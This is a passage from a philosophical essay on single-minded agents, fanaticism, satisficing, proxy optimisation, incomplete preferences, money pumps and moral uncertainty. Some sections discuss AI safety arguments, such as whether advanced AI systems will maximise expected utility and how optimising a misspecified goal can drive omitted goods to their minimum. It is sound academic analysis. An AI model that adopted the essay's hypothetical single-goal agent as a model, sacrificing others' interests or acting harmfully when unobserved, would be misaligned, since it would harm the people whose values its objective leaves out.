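Rawls's own test of a rational plan makes it hard to say more. A plan passes if the person would choose it with *deliberative rationality*, which roughly means after careful reflection on all the relevant facts. If the plan also respects the principles of justice, and the person carries it out and finds it worthwhile, Rawls sees no grounds for saying he should have done something else. The chess player's plan could pass the test, because he could reflect for years, learn exactly what he is missing, and still want only a higher rating.

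Perhaps few people would choose a life devoted to one goal after reflection, because most people care about several things. If a man loves his wife, his garden and chess, and gives up the first two to have a tidy rule for making decisions, he makes a mistake by his own standards, because he loses things he wants. Rawls's remark about disfiguring oneself for the sake of system describes him well. But someone who has only ever wanted a higher chess rating gives up nothing he wants by pursuing it alone. Rawls's argument shows that people with many aims shouldn't pretend to have one, but not that it is irrational to have only one.

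Rawls gives the principles of justice priority over everyone's plan of life, so the chess player may not cheat or steal to improve his rating. But this is a moral requirement, and an agent that cares only about its rating would need some further reason to obey it.

### Satisficing and moderate preferences

People often recommend moderation as an alternative to maximising. Schmidtz (1992), in *Rationality within Reason*, shows that this advice confuses moderation with satisficing. A *satisficer* stops searching as soon as she finds an option that is good enough, while an optimiser stops when she has looked at everything or thinks that more searching isn't worthwhile. *Moderation* concerns how much a person wants. Someone who will settle for nothing less than being a millionaire by thirty is a satisficer with immoderate wants, and someone with modest wants may look for the best way to satisfy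 them.

Suppose a buyer has found a house worth 80 units of utility to her. Another day of searching would lower her utility by 2 units and give her a one-in-ten chance of finding a house worth 90. The expected gain from finding a better house is only 1 unit, so an optimiser stops. A satisficer whose standard is 75 also stops, but she doesn't have to estimate the chance of finding something better. This is an advantage when information is hard to get. As Schmidtz says, finding the optimal moment to stop looking for better toothpaste can be a waste of time. He mentions the philosopher Jay Rosenberg, who listed the features he wanted in a house and resolved to take the first one that had 85 per cent of them. The first house he saw had exactly 85 per cent, so he bought it.

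Schmidtz explains such choices by distinguishing a *local* optimum, the best result in one part of life, from a *global* optimum, the best life as a whole. Someone who insisted on the best house, the best job and the best toothpaste would have no time left to enjoy any of them. So a person who wants the best life overall will often settle for a good enough result in one part of it.

This doesn't justify knowingly choosing a worse option. In another of Schmidtz's examples, a woman selling her house receives two satisfactory offers at once, for $200,000 and $210,000, and prefers the larger. Michael Slote, who defends satisficing, thinks it can be rational to take the worse of two satisfactory options. Schmidtz replies that being satisfactory can't be a reason to choose the lower offer over the higher one, since both are satisfactory. She would need some other reason, such as liking the family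 who made the lower offer. But then selling to that family may have more utility for her, in which case she is maximising.

Moderate preferences need a different explanation. Slote describes a woman who wants to be a fine lawyer, like her mother, but does not want to be the best lawyer she can be. Schmidtz suggests several reasons for cultivating such a preference. A limited ambition leaves time for her children and her health, and her mother's career gives her a concrete example to follow. She might also value moderation for its own sake.

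We can represent her ambition with a utility function that rises with her skill until she reaches her mother's level, then stays flat. She can maximise this function without becoming a workaholic, because the limit is part of what she wants.

Schmidtz also gives a reason to want more than one thing. People who care about both their families and their ideals may face conflicts that they cannot resolve by calculation, but he thinks that having fewer ends to avoid such conflicts would mean giving up too much. This is a good argument for anyone who wants her life as a whole to go well. Schmidtz holds that no other goal competes with that aim, at least within the theory of rationality. But the chess player may care about his rating and not about his life as a whole. A doctor who wants only to eradicate malaria may know that her work is making her own life worse and still think it worthwhile. To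 show that either is irrational, Schmidtz would have to show that rationality requires people to care about how their own lives go, and the four axioms do not require this.

### What philosophers mean by a fanatic

The doctor is single-minded, but few people would call her a fanatic. The word came into wide use in the sixteenth century, when Martin Luther applied it to radical Protestants such as Thomas Müntzer, a preacher who put his own inspiration above scripture and helped lead the German Peasants' War. In *An Introduction to the Philosophy of Fanaticism*, Katsafanas finds that most philosophers since then have agreed that a fanatic is wholeheartedly committed, rigidly certain, and willing to sacrifice his own interests and other people's.

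In Katsafanas's account, a fanatic has at least one *sacred value*. He won't give it up for any amount of an ordinary value, thinks it wrong even to consider doing so, and holds on to it whatever arguments he hears. Many people who aren't fanatics also have sacred values, but the fanatic needs his to keep his sense of who he is. He also feels it is threatened when other people don't share it, and he identifies with a group devoted to it.

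Cassam, in *Fanaticism*, adds the condition that a fanatic's ideals must be "perverted", or morally objectionable. On his account, fanatics also have unwarranted contempt for other people's interests and ideals, are certain without good grounds, and regard every compromise as a betrayal. He and Katsafanas therefore disagree about whether someone can be a fanatic in a good cause. Katsafanas counts John Brown, who killed supporters of slavery and tried to start an uprising against it, as a fanatic with an admirable goal. Cassam concludes that another abolitionist, William Lloyd Garrison, was a radical and not a fanatic. Garrison admitted to doubts about some of his opinions, invited others to change his mind, and made alliances with people who disagreed with him.

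The table compares these marks with what coherence requires of an agent that values only one thing.

| Mark of a fanatic | Must a coherent agent with one value have it? |
|---|---|
| Sacrifices its other interests to its ideal | Yes, whenever this promotes the ideal |
| Won't give up the ideal for any amount of another good | Yes, because nothing else has value for it |
| Thinks it wrong even to consider such a trade | No, it can work out the result and decline |
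| Is certain without good grounds | No, it can match its confidence to the evidence |
| Holds on to its ideal whatever the arguments | No, the axioms don't say whether its values can change |
| Needs the ideal to keep its sense of self | No |
| Feels threatened when others reject the ideal | No, unless their rejection gets in its way |
| Identifies with a group | No |
| Has contempt for other people's interests | No, but it may give them no weight |
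| Rejects every compromise | No, it accepts those that give it more of what it values |

An agent that rejected every compromise would often get less of what it wants. Suppose a campaigner cares only about how much of a forest survives, and each hectare matters equally to her. She can save half the forest by making a deal with loggers, or fight on with a one-in-ten chance of saving all of it and otherwise lose everything. She should make the deal. Refusing could be coherent if she also valued never having dealt with loggers, but then she would no longer care only about the forest. Cassam, drawing on Avishai Margalit, traces the refusal to compromise to an obsession with purity.

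Coherence doesn't rule out fanaticism either. Cassam takes an example from R. M. Hare, in which a liberal asks a Nazi whether he would still favour exterminating the Jews if he discovered that he was Jewish. A truly fanatical Nazi would answer that he too should die. He applies his principle consistently, so we can't refute him by pointing to a contradiction.

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay on the causes of mass atrocities, describes a "fanatical triad" of absolute certainty, a division of humanity into good and evil, and a willingness to use any means. It also describes a hypothetical "Bayesian Nazi" who isn't absolutely certain and so could still change his mind. How much this helps depends on what he is uncertain about. If he doubts his beliefs about race, evidence could lead him to give up his policies, but if his hatred is a basic value that doesn't depend on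 those beliefs, better evidence might only make him more effective at acting on it.

The second-to-last mark is therefore less reassuring than it looks. A chess player who cares only about his rating has no contempt for his rivals, but he would have no reason not to poison one of them if it would raise his rating and he was sure not to be caught.

### When the goal is slightly wrong

Even if it is not irrational to put one goal above everything else, there may be practical reasons not to pursue that goal to the limit. People in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, have warned each other that maximising is dangerous. Nobody is sure exactly what is good, and a small mistake about that may do little harm until someone pursues the wrong goal as hard as they can.

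Neth analyses this danger with a simple model in *Against Proxy Optimization*. Suppose the true goal is to maximise the sum of happiness, x, and beauty, y. Neither can be negative, and because resources are limited, 2^x + 2^y can't exceed 20. Beauty is hard to measure, so the agent maximises happiness alone. The table shows what happens when it starts with 3 units of each.

| Happiness (what the agent maximises) | Beauty | True utility |
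|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
| 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

At first the agent has resources to spare, so more happiness makes things better. Then it takes resources from beauty. It gives up two units of beauty for the last quarter unit of happiness, and ends up worse off than when it started.

Neth discusses a theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell about artificial agents with simplified goals. If every good uses up resources, maximising a measure that omits some goods will eventually push all the omitted ones to their lowest possible level. But Neth points out that this isn't always a disaster. If the agent had started with 2 units of each good, its true utility would have risen from 4 to 4.25. The harm depends on how low the omitted goods can fall and how much they matter.

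Carlsmith discusses a more dramatic version of the argument, also from Yudkowsky. Someone who left boredom out of an account of human values might design a future in which people repeat one perfect experience forever. Carlsmith doesn't think the argument proves that every small error is fatal. A slightly wrong goal and the right one may agree in ordinary cases, and we would need to know when and why they differ in extreme ones.

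An agent that knows its utility function completely doesn't make this mistake about its own values. In Neth's example, it would maximise x + y and choose about 3.32 units of each, for a true utility of 6.64. It has no reason to choose a different mix, because shifting towards either happiness or beauty would lower its utility. If the case for moderation is that we might be wrong about what we value, it doesn't apply to such an agent.

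But complete knowledge protects only the agent's own values, and other people may value things that its utility function leaves out. Carlsmith points out that humans also differ from one another, so if small differences are dangerous under extreme optimisation, each of us has reason to fear the others. An agent that knew for certain it valued only happiness would remove all beauty without regret, and people who love beauty would have good reason to stop it.

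### Reasons that survive complete knowledge

An agent can know exactly what it values and still be unable to measure it. A head teacher may be certain that she cares about her pupils' understanding and not their test scores, but she can observe only the scores directly. If she pushes the scores as high as possible, her teachers may drill pupils in exam technique and teach them less. Knowing her values completely wouldn't prevent this, because her mistake would be about how scores are related to understanding.

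Measurement errors also make the option with the highest estimate look better than it is. Suppose a donor estimates how much good each of a hundred charities does. The charity with the highest estimate is probably good, but it probably also benefited from an error in its favor. If the real differences between charities and the errors both follow bell curves of the same width, she should expect the winner's true advantage over the average to be half of what she estimated. A rational agent makes this correction before it chooses. It may still give everything to the same charity, because the correction is a reason to be less confident but not necessarily a reason to split the money.

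Uncertainty about facts can also be a reason to go slowly. Suppose a scientist who cares only about curing one disease has 100 units of money and two possible treatments to develop. One of them is worthless, but she doesn't know which. If each unit spent on the right treatment does one unit of good, putting everything into one of them now has an expected value of 50. If she first spends 5 units on a trial that identifies the right one, she can put the other 95 into it and do 95 units of good. So she has a good reason to wait for evidence even though she cares about only one goal.

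Some reasons for balance don't depend on ignorance. *When Goodharting is optimal* argues that going all out for one goal is sometimes the best choice, even when it may be the wrong goal. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Diminishing returns and the possibility of gains from trade are among the features that can make going all out a bad choice. An agent that knows its utility function already takes its own diminishing returns into account, as the one that divided its hundred hours almost evenly did, but gains from trade depend on other people.

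Suppose the scientist can do 100 units of good alone. With a hospital's help she could do 150, but the hospital will help only if she spends some of her time on its other patients, which would lower the total to 130. She should accept, even though she places no value on those patients. Few people can achieve much without others, and others will rarely help someone who breaks agreements or would sacrifice them for the cause. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* lists difficulty building broad coalitions among the fanatic's main disadvantages.

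The same essay notes that fanatics also have advantages, including devoted followers and a greater willingness to use extreme measures. An uncompromising demand can also be a good tactic. According to one historian, whom Cassam follows, Garrison demanded immediate and unconditional emancipation partly because an extreme demand would bring larger concessions from people who wanted to compromise. Whether cooperation favours moderation therefore depends on the circumstances.

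It also depends on how much power the agent has. If the scientist could do 140 units of good alone, she would turn the hospital down, and its other patients would get nothing from her. If she cared about those patients even slightly for their own sake, she would still have some reason to help them even after she stopped needing the hospital.

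## Must a rational agent be able to rank all its values?

The chess player and the agent that divides its hundred hours can each rank any two prospects, as the completeness axiom requires. In Elizabeth Anderson's example, loving parents give each child its due without ranking the children's worth, so they leave some pairs unranked. Von Neumann and Morgenstern, the founders of expected utility theory, thought it "very dubious" that completeness was a suitable idealisation. Robert Aumann, who in 1962 gave the first systematic treatment of expected utility without the axiom, found it "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint" (quoted in McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2021, *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*).

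If a rational agent's ranking can have gaps, the agent need not have a single utility function. It might then avoid having to choose between bounded and unbounded utility, and so between timidity and recklessness.

### Incommensurable and incomparable

Chang calls two values *incommensurable* if no common unit measures both, and two options *incomparable* if no positive relation, such as "better than" or "equally good", holds between them. She recommends keeping the word "incommensurable" close to its origin in the Pythagoreans' discovery that if a square's side is 1, no ratio of whole numbers gives the length of its diagonal.

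Options with incommensurable values can still be comparable, since one can be better than the other even if the difference can't be expressed as a number. Comparability is enough for completeness, which requires only a ranking.

Other philosophers, including Joseph Raz, call two options "incommensurable" when neither is better and they are not equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* follows this usage. Incommensurability in this sense threatens completeness if a rational agent's preferences should follow its judgements of value.

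### The small-improvement argument

Raz imagines a person choosing between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither seems better. A small change to one career can test whether they are equally good. Suppose the legal career pays £80,000 a year, and a firm offers £81,000 for the same work.

1. The legal career at £80,000 is neither better nor worse than the musical one.
2. The legal career at £81,000 is better than the legal career at £80,000.
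3. The legal career at £81,000 is not better than the musical one.
4. If the two original careers were equally good, anything better than one would be better than the other. So they are not equally good.

Chang named this the "Small Improvement Argument". R. Duncan Luce had already published a version about preferences in 1958, which he credited to Howard Raiffa.

One reply is that the person doesn't know enough. If she could foresee both lives in full, she might find that one was better. This is plausible for careers, but less so for Derek Parfit's example of a literary prize, where the judges can read everything that the two poets and the novelist have written. A judge who thinks the second poet slightly better than the first may still not think him better than the novelist.

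John Broome explains the career example by vagueness, since "better than" may have borderline cases, just as "heap" does. On this view, it is indeterminate whether the legal career is better than, worse than or exactly as good as the musical one, but it is not false that one of these relations holds. Gustafsson's 2016 article *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* identifies incomplete preferences and indeterminate ones as the two standard readings of the example.

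Chang argues that there is a fourth way for things to compare, which she calls being *on a par*. Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo was more creative than the other, and their fields differ too much for them to be exactly equal. To show that they are still comparable, she imagines a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, in which each is slightly less creative than the one before and the last is clearly less creative than Mozart. If such a small difference can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, then Mozart is comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo. Like the devil's trades, this argument relies on the assumption that no single small step can make the decisive difference, so someone who attributes the problem to vagueness can resist it.

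These theories concern how good the careers are and don't directly determine what a rational person must prefer. Wlodek Rabinowicz proposes that two things are on a par if it is permissible to prefer either one. On his account, one graduate could prefer law and another music, and both could have complete preferences. The argument from careers may therefore show only that rationality does not require a particular ranking. A defender of completeness can agree and still insist that each graduate must have some ranking of her own.

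### Gaps and indifference

Thornley (2023) argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that an agent can have incomplete preferences even if it ends up doing something whenever it faces a choice. Suppose an agent can have either of two pots of ten dollar bills and picks one at random. If someone adds a dollar to one pot, the agent will take that pot, so it was indifferent before. Now suppose the agent must choose between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album. Adding a dollar to the egg may leave the agent as undecided as before. In that case, it has a *preferential gap* between the egg and the album, and its preferences are incomplete.

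An agent can have complete preferences without having thought about every pair of options. Gustafsson compares a rational agent to a calculator, which can work out any sum on request without storing the answers in advance. He objects that when an agent's preferences have a gap, its method sometimes gives no answer, and this can cost the agent money.

### The money pump for completeness

The agent prefers the legal career at £80,000 (A) to the same career at £79,000 (A-minus), but has no preference between either of them and the musical career (B). It has an offer of A.

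1. Someone offers to swap A for B. The agent doesn't prefer A to B, so it may accept.
2. Someone then offers to swap B for A-minus. The agent doesn't prefer B to A-minus, so it may accept again.
3. The agent now has the legal career at £79,000, although it could have kept the same career at £80,000.

This argument shows only that the agent may make these trades. It could also have kept A, or stopped at B, without acting against any preference, and a critic can say that it should have done one of these. Gustafsson calls a pump like this *non-forcing* and looks for a stronger one.

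In a version he takes from Peter Hammond, the agent first chooses between two pairs of options, then picks one option from the chosen pair. One pair is A-minus and B, and the other is A and B-minus, where B-minus is the musical career at slightly lower pay. Whichever pair the agent chooses, it may then pick the worse version of a career whose better version was in the other pair. It can't rule this out at the first step, but it can avoid the loss at the second by taking A or B, so the pump is still non-forcing.

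Gustafsson's strongest version uses a principle of precaution. He uses the original pump to argue for this principle, assuming that the agent has rational beliefs and preferences and knows in advance what offers it will face.

1. Going from A to B to A-minus is an irrational sequence of choices.
2. If so, at least one choice in the sequence is irrational.
3. The second choice isn't irrational, because A is no longer available and the agent doesn't prefer B to A-minus.
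4. So if the agent makes both swaps, the first one is irrational.
5. Whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the agent later happens to do. So the first swap is irrational even if the agent would have stopped at B.

The agent must therefore keep A, which protects it from the original money pump. But the same caution makes it lose money when it faces the following four offers, where A-minus-minus is the legal career at £78,000.

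| Offer | If the agent accepts | If it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A-minus | goes on to offer 2 |
| 2 | A-minus-minus | goes on to offer 3 |
| 3 | B | goes on to offer 4 |
| 4 | B-minus | keeps A |

The agent reasons backwards from the last offer. At offer 4, it has no preference between A and B-minus, so it might take either. At offer 3, refusing could therefore leave it with B-minus instead of B, and could not get it anything it prefers to B, so it would accept B as a precaution. At offer 2, it would therefore be choosing between A-minus-minus and B, and might take either. At offer 1, refusing could leave it with A-minus-minus, and could not get it anything it prefers to A-minus. So it accepts A-minus and loses £1,000 a year, although it could have kept A by refusing every offer.

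Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness. If a rational agent can leave some options unranked, his defence of those three axioms, as it stands, doesn't apply to that agent.

### Remembering what one has turned down

Thornley suggests a policy that blocks all these pumps. The agent never chooses an option that is worse, by its own preferences, than one it has already turned down. An agent that has given up A for B will then refuse A-minus. In the sequence of four offers, it can refuse the first. Having turned down A-minus, it must also refuse A-minus-minus. It can then accept B, or turn B down and keep A because the policy now forbids B-minus, and it loses nothing either way.

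The policy would be unattractive if it sometimes made the agent act against its preferences, but Thornley argues that this can't happen if the agent has transitive preferences and foresees its options. Suppose the agent turned down X and must now choose between Y, which is worse than X, and Z, which is worse than Y. The policy forbids Y because it is worse than X. But by transitivity, Z is worse than X too, so an agent that foresaw these options would have taken X.

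Gustafsson would object to this policy because he thinks that once A is gone, its earlier availability is like a sunk cost, and only the agent's preference between the remaining options should guide its choice. The policy does have the odd consequence that two agents with the same preferences may both be choosing between B and A-minus, yet only the one that used to have A must refuse A-minus.

But this seems a minor drawback. Lin could avoid losing money on her St Petersburg ticket only by resolving to ignore a preference that she would later have, whereas the agent with a gap has no preference between B and A-minus to ignore. It just needs some way to pick between them, and it can use its history to do so at no cost. Under Gustafsson's principle of precaution, it should pay £1,000 to protect itself against a choice it can easily avoid. In *Pick the sugar*, which concerns a choice between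 a scuba-diving holiday and a safari, Bradley likewise concludes that an agent can have incomplete preferences and still choose rationally over time.

Petersen (2023) turns the policy into a formal rule in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. The agent picks any currently acceptable plan that isn't worse than another plan it could have chosen earlier. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule avoids sure losses, including in a wide range of cases where it is uncertain what will happen. The proofs require only that the agent's preferences never form a cycle containing a strict preference, which is a weaker condition than full transitivity.

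Petersen's essay argues that the rule doesn't gradually fill the gaps in an agent's preferences. After giving up A for B, the agent refuses A-minus every time, just as if it preferred B to A. Petersen compares it to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it picked the hay arbitrarily and could just as well have picked the water. A commenter on the essay objects that such an agent picks a plan at the outset and from then on behaves as though its preferences were complete. Petersen replies that an agent offered A, a slightly better version of A, and B might pick B once and the better version of A the next time, whereas an agent that preferred B would pick it both times.

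The two sides disagree partly about what a preference is. If it is only a pattern in what an agent does, the agent's behaviour on any one occasion may show no gap in its ranking, but the gap remains if a preference includes what the agent would have been equally willing to do. Petersen allows the agent to fill some gaps when it meets options it had never considered, but proves that this stays within limits and never completes the ranking.

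### Will capable machines maximise expected utility?

Some writers on artificial intelligence have used money pumps to predict how advanced systems will behave. They claim that "coherence theorems" prove that any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to give up things it values for no gain. Thornley examined the theorems they cite and found that none of them proves this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem isn't about such losses. The "Dutch book" theorems are, but they apply only to an agent's beliefs. The Complete Class Theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete.

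*Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales 2023) evaluates the prediction for systems with roughly human cognitive abilities or better. Bales divides the argument into three premises and rejects all of them. The first is that agents that violate any of the four axioms are exploitable, meaning someone could lead them through a series of trades to a sure loss. The second is that advanced systems will not be exploitable. The third is that knowing a system behaves as if it maximises expected utility helps us predict what it will do.

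Against the first premise, Bales points out that nobody has found a money pump for continuity. An agent that violates this axiom might pay a penny to avoid a 10 per cent risk of some disaster, and the same penny to avoid a 1 per cent risk, a 0.1 per cent risk and so on. That may be unwise, but each penny buys the agent a lower risk. Bales's argument doesn't depend on gaps in the agent's preferences. Unlike Thornley, he suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds when the aim is to model how such systems behave.

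Against the second, he argues that immunity to money pumps is less valuable than it seems. An exploitable preference does no harm unless somebody knows about it and can offer the right trades. Fraudsters and powerful rivals usually take advantage of people in other ways, which satisfying the axioms would not prevent. Checking every choice against the axioms also takes computing power that a system could put to better use. Company boards face fierce competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences.

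His objection to the third premise bears most directly on fanaticism. With enough freedom in describing outcomes, we can fit a utility function to any behaviour. For example, someone who pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get an apple back seems to have cyclic preferences, but we can also describe her as valuing a banana most at the first moment, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third. So we can't tell whether an agent that maximises expected utility gambles on long odds, pursues one goal or does neither until we know something about its utilities.

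Bales suggests a weaker argument in place of the original. Pressure to be competent may push advanced systems towards behaving roughly like expected utility maximisers, especially in common situations where others are likely to exploit them. To get useful predictions, we would have to defend specific claims about what these systems will value, perhaps by studying how people train current ones. He also recommends using several models side by side, including game theory and looser ideas of goal-directed behaviour.

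### Several utility functions at once

An agent with gaps in her ranking can still follow a precise theory. Suppose the traveller from the earlier example still likes Cardiff best and Amsterdam least, but can't name the exact lottery between them that is as good as Bangkok. She prefers Bangkok if the lottery's chance of Cardiff is below 60 per cent, prefers the lottery if it is above 80 per cent, and has no preference in between. We can describe her with two utility functions. Both give Amsterdam 0 and Cardiff 1, but the first gives Bangkok 0.6 and the second 0.8.

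Under the general rule stated by McCarthy and colleagues, one prospect is at least as good as another exactly when every function in the set gives it at least as high an expected utility. It is better if at least one function also gives it a higher expected utility. If one function gives the first prospect a higher expected utility and another function gives the second a higher one, the prospects are unranked. In a setting where probabilities also come from the agent's preferences, Nau shows in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* that dropping completeness leads to a convex set of expected utilities, which contains every weighted average of its members. Adding such averages never changes the ranking. If the functions with Bangkok at 0.6 and at 0.8 rank two prospects the same way, so does the one with Bangkok at 0.7.

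Preferences of this kind are always transitive and satisfy independence and a form of continuity. McCarthy and colleagues show that some very complicated rankings also meet these conditions, although no set of functions represents them. But every ranking that meets the conditions can be represented by a set of functions when, for example, every prospect has finitely many outcomes drawn from a list that we could number 1, 2, 3 and so on.

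Under this theory, an agent can prefer a gamble to a certain option without preferring any of the gamble's possible results to that option. This drawback doesn't arise when preferences are complete. In Lederman's *Of marbles and matchsticks*, Mira loves marbles and matchsticks for very different reasons. Suppose an agent like her has one utility function that counts marbles and another that counts matchsticks. It can have four of each for certain, or toss a coin for either ten marbles or ten matchsticks. It prefers the toss, because the expected result is five of each, which is higher on both functions. But it doesn't rank either possible result against four of each, because each result gives it more of one thing and none of the other.

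This violates *Negative Dominance*, a principle Lederman names in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023). It requires that if one lottery is better than another, at least one of its outcomes is better than at least one outcome of the other. Lederman proves that the principle conflicts with independence when preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of options, and he develops a theory that keeps Negative Dominance. A defender of independence can reply that the agent won't pay to undo the toss, since it doesn't prefer four of each to what it receives. But the agent still has to accept the gamble, even though it won't prefer either result to four of each.

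### Long shots that an agent may take or leave

Suppose an agent's set contains the two utility functions that ranked the devil's trades differently, u(x) = x and u(x) = x/(x+100). The agent can choose 100 units of some good for certain or one of three gambles. The certain option has an expected utility of 100 under the first function and 0.5 under the second.

| Gamble | Expected utility, u(x) = x | Expected utility, u(x) = x/(x+100) | Compared with 100 sure units |
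|---|---|---|---|
| One-in-a-million chance of 10^7 | 10 | 0.000001 | worse |
| One-in-a-million chance of 10^12 | 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | unranked |
| 60% chance of 1,000 | 600 | 0.545 | better |

The agent must refuse the first gamble and take the third, but it may take or refuse the second. No larger prize would change this, because a one-in-a-million chance of anything has an expected utility below 0.5 under the second function. So the agent is not reckless, which would require it to prefer the long shot once the prize is large enough.

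The bounded agent had to save 10,000 people for certain rather than accept a 99 per cent chance of saving a billion. This agent's two functions rank those options differently, so it may try to save the billion. It is still timid by the definition given earlier, because for some slight falls in probability no prize makes it prefer the riskier option. But it may accept such trades, which the bounded agent had to refuse.

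Without Thornley's policy, this freedom can cause a loss. Suppose the agent starts with a one-in-a-million chance of 10^12 units, swaps it for 100 sure units, then swaps those for a one-in-a-million chance of 10^11. Each swap is between unranked options, but the agent ends up with the same odds of a prize one-tenth the size. The policy prevents this by forbidding the second swap.

The policy does not protect the agent from the devil. The agent makes the first five trades because both functions rank them above stopping. After that, the first function always ranks taking the next ticket higher, and the second always ranks stopping higher. No later ticket is worse than one the agent has given up, so the agent may stop at the fifth or accept all 50,000 and almost certainly die that night. If it always follows the bounded function when the two disagree, it will behave exactly like the bounded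 agent and be just as cautious. Incomplete preferences permit the agent to refuse the long shot but give it no reason to do so.

They don't always do even that. Suppose every function in a finite set is unbounded and increases with the payoff. Take any sure payoff and any probability above zero.

1. Each function in the set favours the gamble once the prize is large enough, because it has no upper limit.
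2. The required prize may differ from one function to another, but a finite set has a largest requirement.
3. A prize above that satisfies every function, so the agent prefers the gamble.

For example, an agent with the utility functions u(x) = x and u(x) = √x might compare 100 sure units with a one-in-a-million chance of y units. The gamble is better under the first function if y is more than 10^8, and under the second if y is more than 10^14. Any prize above 10^14 therefore makes the gamble better under both, so the agent is reckless despite the gaps in its ranking.

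| Functions in a finite set | A tiny enough chance of a vast enough prize |
|---|---|
| All unbounded | the agent must take it |
| All bounded | the agent must refuse it |
| Some of each | the agent may take or refuse it |

The proof works only if the set is finite. Consider the infinite set of functions x/(x+100) + x/n, for every positive integer n. Each is unbounded, but the larger n is, the wider the range of x over which the function stays close to the bounded function x/(x+100). When n is 10 million, a one-in-a-million chance of 10^12 units has an expected utility of about 0.1, while 100 sure units have a utility of about 0.5. A large enough prize would reverse that ranking, but however large the prize, the sure units still rank higher on functions with a large enough n, so the agent is never required to gamble at those odds.

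An agent can know preferences like these completely. The agent whose set contains x and x/(x+100) can work out, for any two prospects, whether it prefers one, is indifferent or has a gap. It isn't unsure which of the two functions is really its own, and further reflection needn't reveal one. Yet the agent can't be described as maximising the expectation of any single function. Since it prefers neither the sure 100 units nor the one-in-a-million chance of 10^12, such a function would have to give both the same expected utility. A sure 101 units would then have a higher expected utility than the gamble, but the agent would still prefer neither because its two functions would still disagree, just as an extra £1,000 didn't make law better than music.

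## Does certainty about its own values make an agent more fanatical?

An agent with gaps in its ranking can still know exactly what it prefers, but most people are less sure about what matters. Someone might think that extra years of life probably add less and less value, or lean towards utilitarianism but still take seriously the view that equality matters for its own sake. Such doubts affect the different kinds of fanaticism differently. They give an agent a reason to listen to other people, but they can also make a cautious agent reckless.

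### How a little doubt leads to recklessness

Suppose an agent wants to do what is best and is considering two theories about the value of a long life. It has 99 per cent confidence, or *credence*, in a theory on which x years have a value of x/(x+100), and 1 per cent credence in a theory on which they have a value of x. Many philosophers think we should treat doubt about values like doubt about facts, and take an average weighted by credence. An agent that does this has the utility function 0.99x/(x+100) + 0.01x.

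If the agent were certain of the first theory, it would stop after five of the devil's trades. If it has 1 per cent credence in the second theory, it accepts all 50,000 trades and almost certainly dies that night. It would do the same with a credence of one in a billion, because the bounded part of its utility can never exceed 1, while the other part grows almost tenfold with every trade. The agent with nine bounded values and one unbounded value had the same problem.

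The agent in the previous section used these same two functions without averaging them, and could take or refuse a long shot whenever the functions ranked those options differently. An agent that averages them loses that freedom and must take the long shot if the prize is large enough.

Beckstead and Thomas give an argument that doesn't depend on how we compare the two theories, so it avoids the objection that averaging them is meaningless without a common unit. It rests on three assumptions.

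1. Each theory in which the agent has some credence ranks prospects with finitely many outcomes by expected utility, using its own utility function.
2. The agent's preferences also rank these prospects by expected utility, using a function u.
3. If A is at least as good as B on every one of the theories, the agent finds A at least as good as B. If A is also better on one of them, the agent prefers A. (This is the *Pareto assumption*.)

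It then follows from a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955 that u is a weighted sum of the theories' utility functions:

u = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₙuₙ,

where every weight is positive. Harsanyi had people in mind instead of theories, with u representing the preferences of a social planner.

To see why the theorem holds, suppose two prospects have the same expected utility on every theory. By the Pareto assumption, the agent must be indifferent between them, so its own expected utility depends only on the expected utilities the theories assign. Tossing a coin between two prospects averages all of these expected utilities, including the agent's own, and only a weighted sum (plus a constant, which doesn't affect choices) has this property. No weight can be zero, because the agent would then ignore a theory that ranks one prospect above another when the other theories rank them equally.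 So if any of the theories is reckless, u contains a positive multiple of an unbounded function, and the agent is reckless too.

This argument assumes that the theories roughly agree about which payoffs are good. If an extra life adds value on one theory and subtracts it on another, the two effects could cancel out, though Beckstead and Thomas regard such cases as highly exceptional. They also note that the Pareto assumption is most plausible when the chances of the outcomes don't depend on which theory is true.

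An agent that averages in this way can avoid recklessness only if it has zero credence in every reckless theory. So an agent that was certain that every year adds the same value would still be reckless after becoming 99 per cent confident in a bounded theory. Beckstead and Thomas think it is hard to give reckless theories zero credence, because the alternatives also have serious problems.

Certainty about a bounded function therefore protects an agent from recklessness, but that certainty is hard to justify if the function is supposed to measure how good outcomes are. If the function just summarises the agent's preferences, the agent only has to know that it would refuse the devil's sixth trade, and it can know this even while philosophers disagree about the value of a million years of life.

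### Ways to avoid averaging

Beckstead and Thomas suggest we could also treat their conclusion as an objection to averaging. One alternative is My Favourite Theory, which Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defend. On this view, the agent's preferences should match the theory in which it has the most credence. The agent with 99 per cent credence in the bounded theory would then stop after five trades. But an agent with 40 per cent credence in an unbounded theory and 30 per cent in each of two bounded ones would have to be reckless, even though it thinks value probably has a limit. We could also deny that there are any interesting rules about how an agent's preferences should reflect its doubts about value. Beckstead and Thomas mention that Brian Weatherson might hold this view.

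In *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023) compare several other rules. They use "fanaticism" to mean that theories in which an agent has little credence determine what it does. Unlike recklessness, this can happen even when the agent knows what each option will lead to.

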